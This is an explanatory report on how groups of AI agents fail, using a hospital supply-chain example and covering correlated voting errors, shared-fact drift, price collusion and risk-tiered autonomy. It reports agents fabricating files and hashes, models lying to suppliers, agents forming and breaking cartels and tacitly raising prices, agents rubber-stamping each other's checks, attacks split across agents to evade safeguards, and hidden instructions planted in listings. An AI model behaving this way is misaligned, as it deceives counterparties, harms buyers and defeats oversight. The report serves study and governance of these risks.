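One remedy is to check the final result against the original request, in addition to checking that each agent did its part. In a test by Cemri and colleagues, adding such a check raised the success rate by 15.6%. The hospital could have a program compare the truck booking with the vaccine's storage instructions before anything ships. Reid and colleagues also recommend looking for implausible values at each handoff and saving earlier states that the system can return to. None of this helps if the request itself was wrong. If the ordering agent misread the stockroom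 record and asked for 400 vials, a delivery of 400 would match the request, so the check has to include the record.

### False agreement

A deployer might instead ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents judge whether a medicine needs refrigeration, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

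**0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972**

If the three agents err independently, the majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If they always err on the same medicines, the error rate stays at 10%, and the two extra agents the hospital paid for do not reduce it.

Shared errors also make disagreement between agents less useful as a warning. With independent errors, the three agents disagree on 27% of medicines, and the hospital could send those to a pharmacist. When the agents all agree, they are wrong about once in 700 cases. If they always err together, they never disagree, so no medicines go to the pharmacist and one answer in ten is wrong.

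Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models using two public collections of test answers and a task of rating job applicants. In one collection, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

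These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they cannot be used directly in the voting calculation. They do show that a wrong majority forms more easily than it would by chance.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but a more recent test found an even stronger pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one presumably lowered it too.

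Agents can also reach false agreement by influencing each other. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can become a tendency to side with the majority. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) isolated this tendency by giving agents no reason to prefer either answer. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

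For nearly all the models, one formula described the chance that an agent picks the first option:

**P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]**

Here *m* is the first option's lead, from −1 when nobody holds it to +1 when everyone does. The "majority force" β (unrelated to the β for spreading errors) measures how strongly the agent follows the group. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 3, if the group is split 60–40 (*m* = 0.2), the next agent has a 77% chance of choosing the leading option. As agents join the majority, the lead grows, which makes the next agent still more likely to join.

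The force usually weakens as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. *Science Advances* published the work in August 2026, but the models date from 2024, and the preprint's timing result for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study shows a basic ingredient of cooperation but doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

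The experiment could not show agents agreeing on something false, because neither option was correct. The same team has since found groups of agents that behaved well individually but unanimously made wrong decisions, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes one case in which agents that criticised each other's work suppressed a correct minority view.

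Blind voting is meant to reduce the group's influence on each agent. Agents answer before they see each other's answers, and the deployer varies the order in which they contribute. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding an agent assigned to dissent and shortening the discussion that agents carry from round to round. But three agents built on the same model can make the same mistake even if they vote blind.

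Mixing models only partly addresses that problem, because the most accurate models also share the most errors. Adding a weaker model for variety can also lower a team's score. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a supervisor scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams built only from the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

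Using one model to check another has the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The hospital would do better to check the refrigeration question against the manufacturer's storage instructions than to get a fourth opinion.

### Slow drift of shared facts

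Agents that work together for weeks build up shared files, memories and habits, which can gradually stop matching reality. The best-documented case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer, email and a lasting memory, and share a group chat. In spring 2025 its agents set out to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it in person with 100 people. By June the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

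AI Digest, the project that runs the Village, describes in its *Season 2 Recap* how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real.

Over four days, all four agents spent more than eight hours each searching for the list. They kept looking even after several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by an AI model, describes o3 reporting hashes (digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. The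 event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests.

One of the organisers had to correct the agents' related belief that the sign-up form had received responses and lost them. He told them that one agent had probably made this up and that "you all recorded it to your memory". Corrections failed partly because a person's message appeared once in the chat, while the false claim stayed in several agents' notes and in a file name, where they kept finding it.

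Drift can also happen when no agent makes anything up. Suppose the ordering agent finds that orders marked "urgent" arrive sooner, so it marks more of them. The sales agent then starts treating "urgent" orders as routine. Each response is reasonable, but after a few months the hospital has no way to signal a real emergency. The companies could prevent this by defining "urgent" in every agent's instructions, for example as "a patient needs this within four hours", and by regularly comparing the agents' use of the word with what the wards needed.

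For shared files, Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each one and on what evidence. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file minutes earlier, with no source, would have distinguished it from a real export. The file system should write the label, since an agent that can invent hashes can also invent a source. The label would not guarantee that the contents were true, and it would help only if agents considered it when reading the file. Mixing models did not stop the error from spreading in the Village, whose four agents came from three companies. The operator removed o3 on 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event.

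Newer models in the same Village planned another event in 2026. When a person asked them to remove duplicates from their shared project folder, they cut it down to a single authoritative file, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. A single file leaves no old copies to contradict a correction, but an error in it reaches every agent that relies on it. Nobody appears to have repeated the mailing-list episode as a controlled test, so it is unclear how much better current models would do.

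### Testing the whole system

A developer can test the ordering agent alone and find that it writes correct orders, and the freight company can test its booking agent and find that it reserves the requested truck. Neither test would reveal the frozen vaccine. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to older research on accidents in which every component worked as designed but their interaction caused harm, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

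Tests on small groups of agents can also miss problems that appear in larger ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had groups of agents settle on one of two words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a bias that single agents already had, or create a new one. For one pair of words, agents based on Llama preferred the first word individually, but groups of six or more chose the second, according to City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work. The size at which a group's choice became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

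Reid and colleagues advise starting in a sandbox with few agents and a small action space, then expanding both as the results justify it. The agents need to interact over many rounds, because drift and false agreement take time to develop. For the hospital, a good test would introduce an error at the first step, such as "40 boxes" in place of "40 vials", and record how far it spreads before something stops it. The test could then repeat the same order with a missing temperature, or with an empty file labeled as a delivery schedule.

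Such a test is easiest when one organisation controls every agent. The hospital does not, so it would need the distributor and the freight company to supply working copies of their agents and connect them to a simulated warehouse and simulated trucks. They would also need to tell the hospital when they change a model or an instruction, because the system handling orders in April may differ from the one that passed the test in March.

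## Bargaining and price coordination between agents of different owners

The distributor has a good reason not to give the hospital a working copy of its sales agent. The agent's instructions may include the lowest price it will accept, and the hospital could soon find that price by running the copy a thousand times. The hospital has the same reason to withhold its ordering agent, which has access to the hospital's budget. The two agents therefore usually interact for the first time during a real purchase.

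All three companies lose if a vaccine freezes, but only the hospital loses if its ordering agent pays 12 euros for a box of gloves it could have bought for 10. The distributor's records show a good sale, so nobody there has any reason to report a problem. The hospital can read its own agent's log, but it can't see the sales agent's instructions or the lower offers that the sales agent held back. Reid and colleagues name such conflicting incentives as a source of new failures under federated governance.

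### What a weaker agent costs its owner

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied bargaining between agents of different owners using real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then traded on the company's Slack with a budget of $100, and no person approved any deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for the same snowboard the buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

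Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% to 13% per deal. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

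The owners did not notice, rating deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

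These were second-hand goods in one office, and used goods such as bikes have no list price. A weak agent has less room to lose money on products with a list price, such as paper towels. The gap could be wider for medicines, where discounts are often confidential. A purchasing office that reads only the finished deals will probably think they look fair, so the hospital could check for a gap by alternating two models from week to week and comparing the prices they get.

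An agent can also lose money before any haggling starts. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built at Microsoft, where agents for customers ordered from agents for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

**benefit = value × fit − price**

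Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing, so a cheap order without one required dish is worse than no order. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. When agents had to search for themselves, going from 3 search results to 100 cut the total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

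The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage over later offers at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times in the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor. A distributor facing such buyers would gain more from a faster sales agent than from a lower price. Newer models may be less prone to this, but the hospital can avoid relying on that by having its software hold every quote until a deadline and then show them all to the ordering agent together.

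Better models do not always bargain more honestly. The testing company Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Its paper *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented one. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The second supplier matched that price. If the hospital's agent did this to the distributor, the purchasing office would see a saving and might never learn how the agent got it.

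### When high prices are stable

A hospital with an excellent ordering agent can still overpay if the sellers' agents stop undercutting each other. Suppose a second distributor sells the same gloves. Local hospitals need 100 boxes a week, and each box costs either distributor 5 euros. Every week, each sales agent charges 8 or 10 euros a box. The hospitals buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal.

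| | Second distributor charges 10 | Second distributor charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **First distributor charges 10** | 250 euros each | First earns 0, second earns 300 |
| **First distributor charges 8** | First earns 300, second earns 0 | 150 euros each |

If they compete for only one week, each earns more by charging 8, whatever the other charges. So both charge 8 and earn 150 euros each, though each would have earned 250 if both had charged the higher price.

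Repetition changes this. Suppose each agent charges 10 until the other cuts its price, and then charges 8 forever. Let δ be what a euro of next week's profit is worth this week, a number between 0 and 1 that falls if the market may soon close. An agent that keeps charging 10 earns 250 euros every week. An agent that cuts earns 300 once and 150 every week after that. The high price is stable if

**250 / (1 − δ) ≥ 300 + 150δ / (1 − δ)**

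which simplifies to

**δ ≥ (300 − 250) / (300 − 150) = 1/3**

Most businesses value next week's profit at far more than a third of this week's, so the agents can easily keep the price high. They could do so even with a mild punishment in which both charge 8 for one week after a cut and then return to 10, because δ would only have to be at least 1/2.

The high price is harder to sustain with more sellers. With five distributors, each earns 100 euros a week at the high price and 60 at the low one, while an agent that undercuts alone still earns 300, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.83. Slow detection also makes the high price harder to sustain. If the two original distributors take four weeks to notice a cut, the condition is δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.76. Software removes most of that delay, because agents that check prices every hour can respond to a cut within the hour, and a profit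 is worth almost as much an hour later.

However, this arithmetic only shows that high prices can last once they exist. A price of 8 is also stable when both agents charge it, and the arithmetic does not explain how sellers who never talk would get from 8 to 10.

### High prices without instructions

Economists had already shown that *Q-learning*, an older kind of learning algorithm, can learn to set high prices, but only after long and costly training, and competitors could exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether off-the-shelf language models would also set high prices.

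Their main experiment has two sellers and lasts 300 periods. In each period, a model receives its seller's costs, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote in the previous period. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, punishment or who sets the other price. The two agents cannot communicate.

Customers prefer the cheaper product but do not all switch at once. In the simplest version, where each unit costs 1, the first seller's sales are

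**q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. If each seller simply makes the best reply to the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.47 and earning about 22 per period. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. From there, the best one-period price cut earns about 41, which makes the high price stable if δ is at least roughly 0.4. This is close to the threshold in the glove example.

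Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 42 times with GPT-4, split evenly between two prompts. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits under the first came close to what a single owner would earn. Some prices under the first prompt exceeded the most profitable level, which suggests that the agents were just avoiding low prices and hadn't calculated the ideal one.

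The agents' notes partly explain this. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several periods, much like the punishment in the glove game.

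The result held with random noise, unequal demand, pairs of different algorithms and a much newer model, GPT-5.2. No one has yet tested it in the same way in a real market. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ in other ways. They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, so data from real markets may come soon.

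Sellers' agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves. If one distributor's agent came to sell mostly gloves and the other's mostly vaccines, the hospital would have one serious seller for each product and no rival price to compare.

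### Agents that make and break price agreements

Agents that can write to each other sometimes form cartels openly. In a summer 2026 test by Andon Labs, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed (Reece, 2026, a blog post quoting TechCrunch). Undercutting by one cent, the temptation in the glove game, costs the seller almost nothing per bottle and may win most of the customers.

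Newer models colluded less. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. Developers can apparently train models to refuse an explicit cartel, but that doesn't show that these models would compete hard in Fish and colleagues' market, where no one proposes a cartel for them to refuse.

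Collusion between agents may also continue after its cause is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but earned a reward for accepting it. The agents were given a checking rule they could not satisfy, and they learned to approve each other's work without checking it. Many kept doing so after learning that the reward had stopped, and a financial penalty made no significant difference. When a new agent replaced one partner, the remaining agent kept approving work unchecked, and if the reward was still in place, it led the new agent to do the same.

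Erasing all of the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing only part of it often failed. Repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible also ended the collusion, and the agents then rejected bad work as reliably as new agents did. These agents did not set prices, so the result may not apply to sales agents. But it suggests that an authority could fine one distributor, or make it switch models, without removing the habit of colluding from the notes the agents keep.

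### Why competition law may not reach them

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser contacts between competitors. Neither stops a seller from looking at a rival's public price and deciding alone to match it. A manager who decides against a price cut because competitors would probably match it has normally broken no law. Lawyers call the resulting pattern *tacit* coordination. One practical reason to tolerate it is that a court could hardly order a seller to ignore its competitors' prices.

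Fish and colleagues' agents are a nearly perfect example of this gap. They exchanged no messages, their instructions didn't mention cooperation, and no manager chose the result. Buyers would pay nearly as much as they would to a cartel, but an investigator would find no agreement. The vending-machine emails are easier to recognise as price fixing, though a court would still have to decide whether an agent's promise counts as its owner's.

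Legislators have concentrated on sellers that share software or private data. A bill that US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. It would also make companies disclose their use of pricing algorithms and let authorities audit the algorithms. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressing another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. Two distributors that rent general-purpose models separately and give them only public prices would probably fall outside both the bill and the law.

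Authorities could instead hold companies responsible for understanding their tools. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, took this position in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance." This approach puts pressure on a distributor to investigate, but it does not make tacit coordination an offence.

Rules about instructions would be hard to write, because both prompts used by Fish and colleagues look harmless, yet one led to much higher prices. A regulator could instead test the agent's behaviour by running it in a simulated market and measuring how far its prices rise above the competitive level. The test would have to cover later changes to the prompt, since the company could change a sentence the next day. It would also need an agreed limit, because prices slightly above the competitive level are common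 in markets where people set them.

### Good agents in a bad population

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that developers cannot make a population of agents safe by making each agent safe. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety do the right thing and turn back, but the ten that carry on catch all the fish, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

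Bariach and Law argue that agents that behave well individually can still produce a bad result together, and that no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents. Law and reputation give some protection to people who show restraint, but they think agents have no such "social fabric" yet. They regard training safe agents as essential, but want developers to invest just as seriously in the conditions under which agents meet.

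The hospital could face the same problem in a shortage. Suppose a distributor has 1,000 vials of a medicine, just enough for ten hospitals that need 100 each. If one hospital's ordering agent asks for 300 to be safe, and the distributor fills orders as they arrive, two hospitals may get nothing. The buyers at those two hospitals then tell their agents to order more next month, and before long all ten agents are over-ordering without disobeying their owners.

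In Fish and colleagues' experiment, two agents with acceptable instructions overcharged their customers, which supports the first part of the argument. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, a hacking group got past agents' safeguards by splitting an attack into tasks for separate agents. Anderson concludes that the safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to the group.

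The best-known evidence for the second part comes from Emergence World, in which the company Emergence AI left agents in five simulated societies for 15 days. The agents had to gather scarce energy without stealing, deceiving, hoarding or using violence, and could pass rules with 70% of the vote. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) summarises the results.

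| Model in the society | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Survived all 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents died within a week |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Survived all 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All agents died within four days |
| Mixed | "Medium levels of violence" | 3 of 10 agents survived |

The Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some in the mixed society. Bariach and Law would predict this, although a single mixed society can't show whether the other agents caused the change. Crime rates were also a poor guide to which societies lasted. The Grok and Gemini societies both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but only one survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but died because they did too little to stay alive.

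### Rules, reputation and contracts

One reply to Bariach and Law is that human markets manage the same problem. Traders who have never met rely on marketplace rules, reputations and contracts. Agents could rely on these too, and the harbour in the example would work better with a harbourmaster.

Platforms can already exclude agents. Pattison and colleagues note that companies such as Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity. But platforms wrote many of these rules to keep bots out, which is much easier than making the agents they admit deal fairly. Agents and their developers also keep finding ways around technical blocks. A platform that earns a commission on each sale also has little reason to object to high prices.

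The most encouraging evidence is for rules that remove the incentive to misbehave. In Cahyono's experiment, a penalty had no significant effect, while repairing the faulty checking procedure worked immediately and needed no monitor. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) supports the same conclusion. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office and at first lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling below cost. The shop's business improved when Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as Claudius's manager, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

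The distributor could apply this to the shortage by dividing the 1,000 vials according to what each hospital used last year. An agent would then get the same number whether it asked for 100 or 300, so it would lose nothing by asking for fewer. A hospital with a sudden outbreak would need an exception, so someone would have to check whether the outbreak is real.

Reputation works by the same calculation as the glove game. An agent that can gain 50 euros by breaking a promise will keep the promise if its owner would lose more than that in future business. But this only works if the other side recognises the agent next time, and an owner can restart an agent under a new name in minutes. The record of kept and broken promises therefore has to be tied to the company behind the agent, which is one use for Pattison and colleagues' proposal that agents identify whom they act for.

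Agents also have to tell real records from fake ones. In Magentic Marketplace, businesses that invented reviews and awards drew extra payments from two small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions telling the buyer's agent to choose them often received every payment from the weaker models. The simulation did not include lasting reputations, so it can't show how well they would work.

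*Project Deal* is weak evidence in favour of reputation. Its agents had no formal negotiating protocol, yet the employees went through with the deals. The employees were colleagues who would see each other again, and one told Claude that it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". The restraint may have come from the people behind the agents, and their working relationship is hard to reproduce between strangers on the open internet.

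Using memory and retaliation to enforce good behaviour also helps keep prices high. A public history of every distributor's quotes would help the hospital spot an unusually expensive quote, but it would also show each sales agent immediately when a rival had cut its price, making cuts less worthwhile. A marketplace could avoid some of this by publishing late deliveries and broken promises while showing current quotes only to the buyer who asked for them.

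Contracts can cover much of the rest when the companies know each other. The hospital's supply contract could require the distributor to honour its agent's written quotes, prohibit both sides from inventing competing offers, and give an outside auditor access to both agents' logs. The auditor could then compare what the sales agent offered with what its instructions allowed, without showing the hospital the distributor's lowest price. These terms would not bind the freight company, which has no contract with the hospital. They would also do little about two distributors whose agents had each learned separately not to cut prices. The hospital needs another seller to address that problem, or sealed bids that the distributors' agents cannot see.

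## Limiting autonomy according to risk

Contracts and sealed bids protect the hospital from other companies' agents, but the hospital must also decide which orders its own agent may place without human supervision. Regulators and companies tend to lower the stakes a system may handle as human involvement decreases. The expected-harm formula supports this approach, because without a reviewer the hospital can reduce harm only by making errors less frequent or less serious.

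To apply the rule, an organisation lists the actions an agent could take, rates how much damage each could do and sorts them into tiers. Each tier has a minimum level of human involvement. The tiers apply to actions, so one agent's actions can fall into several tiers.

### Advice from six cyber security agencies

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. They advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping low-value tasks. For example, the hospital may not need an agent to order paper towels if a standing order every Monday would be enough.

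Organisations that use agents should start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand the agents' access and autonomy in phases. They should evaluate the agents continuously to decide when to expand and when to take autonomy away after a failure. An agent approved for low-risk work should be unable to move into riskier work by itself. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an agent with permission to buy cleaning supplies might classify disinfectant for surgical instruments as a cleaning supply and buy it without approval.

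The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also match the type of approval to the stakes. Several agents should agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action should also need a person's approval. In the hospital, a second agent could check a glove order, while a medicine order would also need a pharmacist's approval. The second agent should work from different records, such as the operating schedule, so that the two agents are less likely to make the same error.

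The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks but also has a rule for high-stakes actions. One possible explanation is that a routine task can include a dangerous step, and the agencies' examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Another is that the agencies see the limit as temporary, since they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". The second explanation better fits their advice on phased expansion, which would make little sense if agents could never move beyond low-risk work. But the agencies don't define "low-risk" or explain how to tell when practices, methods and standards have matured.

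### What makes a task risky

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026, treats risk as a combination of the impact and likelihood of a failure, and lists factors that raise each.

| Raises | Factor | Risk is higher when | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use | Errors are hard to tolerate, or important processes depend on the agent | The agent buys medicines as well as office paper |
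| Impact | Sensitive data | The agent can read personal or confidential data, especially if it keeps them between sessions | An order names a patient |
| Impact | Access to external systems | The agent can leak data to outsiders or disrupt their systems | The agent writes to the distributor |
| Impact | Scope of actions | The agent can change records, or has many tools | The agent can edit the stockroom record |
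| Impact | Reversibility | Nobody can easily undo the action | The distributor treats every order as final |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | The agent picks the supplier |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs difficult judgements | The usual medicine is out of stock |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | The agent reads material that outsiders control | The agent reads the distributor's product pages |
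| Likelihood | Outside provider | Another company supplies or runs the agent | The hospital rents an agent that it cannot inspect |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents interact or make decisions together | Three companies' agents arrange one delivery |

The last two factors are new in version 1.5, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and both apply to the hospital. An agent-only purchase scores badly on most of the likelihood factors whatever the agent is buying, and the hospital can do little about that while it deals with other companies' agents. But the hospital controls what its own agent may buy, so its best option is usually to limit the impact.

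Reversibility is hard to judge. IMDA gives entering into a contract or a sale as an example of an action that is hard to reverse, and every order the agent places fits that description. It also lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Taken literally, this would require someone to approve every order, even for paper towels, though IMDA considers constant human oversight impractical at scale. It also lets users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount. If the supply contract lets the buyer return unopened boxes free of charge, an order for gloves is much easier to undo than IMDA's example suggests.

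IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs for these factors. Each organisation has to judge whether the risk that remains after its precautions is tolerable.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent built on its platform, Hero. The change took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

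| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with no engineer involved; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between programs | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
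| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each first-tier action, so the auditor can see what it did and why.

Dayos describes the first tier as fully automated, but the employee who filed the ticket still checks the agent's proposed solution and accepts it or pushes back until the problem is solved. Someone whose new password doesn't work will notice within a minute. No person checks the hospital's order for paper towels in this way, because the "user" on the other side is the distributor's sales agent. If the hospital copied Dayos's first tier, it would be removing a check that Dayos still has.

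The boundaries between tiers are also less clear than they appear in the table. Access requests are in the first tier and permission changes are in the third, though granting access normally means changing a permission. A password reset is fully reversible if it goes to the right employee, but if it goes to an impostor, a second reset won't recover any files the impostor has copied. Scoring an action by its worst plausible outcome is safer. The case study illustrates the method but gives no error rates for any tier, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

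The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels by how independently they act. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels also go to the company's software architects. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. By default, it also keeps agents that come with a vendor's product inside that product, because vendors may not have exhaustively tested what their agents do across platforms. The hospital's purchase depends on crossing that kind of boundary twice, first to the distributor and then to the freight company.

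### Sorting the hospital's orders

The hospital can put Dayos's three questions to its own orders.

| Order | How bad is an error? | Can the hospital undo it? | Can a person review it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper towels | A full cupboard, or a few days without towels | Yes, by returning them or using them later | Yes, but the review costs more than it saves | The agent orders alone and someone audits a sample |
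| Surgical gloves | Latex gloves can set off an allergy, and a shortage can delay operations | Only until staff use the gloves or run out | Yes, if there are only a few orders a week | The agent prepares the order and a buyer approves it |
| Substitute medicine | The wrong strength or ingredient can injure a patient | Only until a patient takes it | Yes, by a pharmacist with time and the right records | The agent lists what is available and a pharmacist chooses and orders |

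Price plays almost no part in these results, because a cheap medicine can still injure a patient.

Most glove orders repeat last month's order, so the hospital could let the agent reorder the same product in the usual quantity without approval and have a buyer approve any new brand or unusual amount. This would save most of the buyer's time and let the buyer focus on the orders most likely to go wrong.

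The agencies' advice and Dayos's rule lead to different results for the substitute medicine. Under the agencies' approval rule, the agent could place the order if other agents and a pharmacist approved it. Dayos would keep the agent out entirely. The hospital's arrangement is in between. The agent can look up stock and prices but cannot order, and it lists the options without recommending one so as not to bias the pharmacist toward one.

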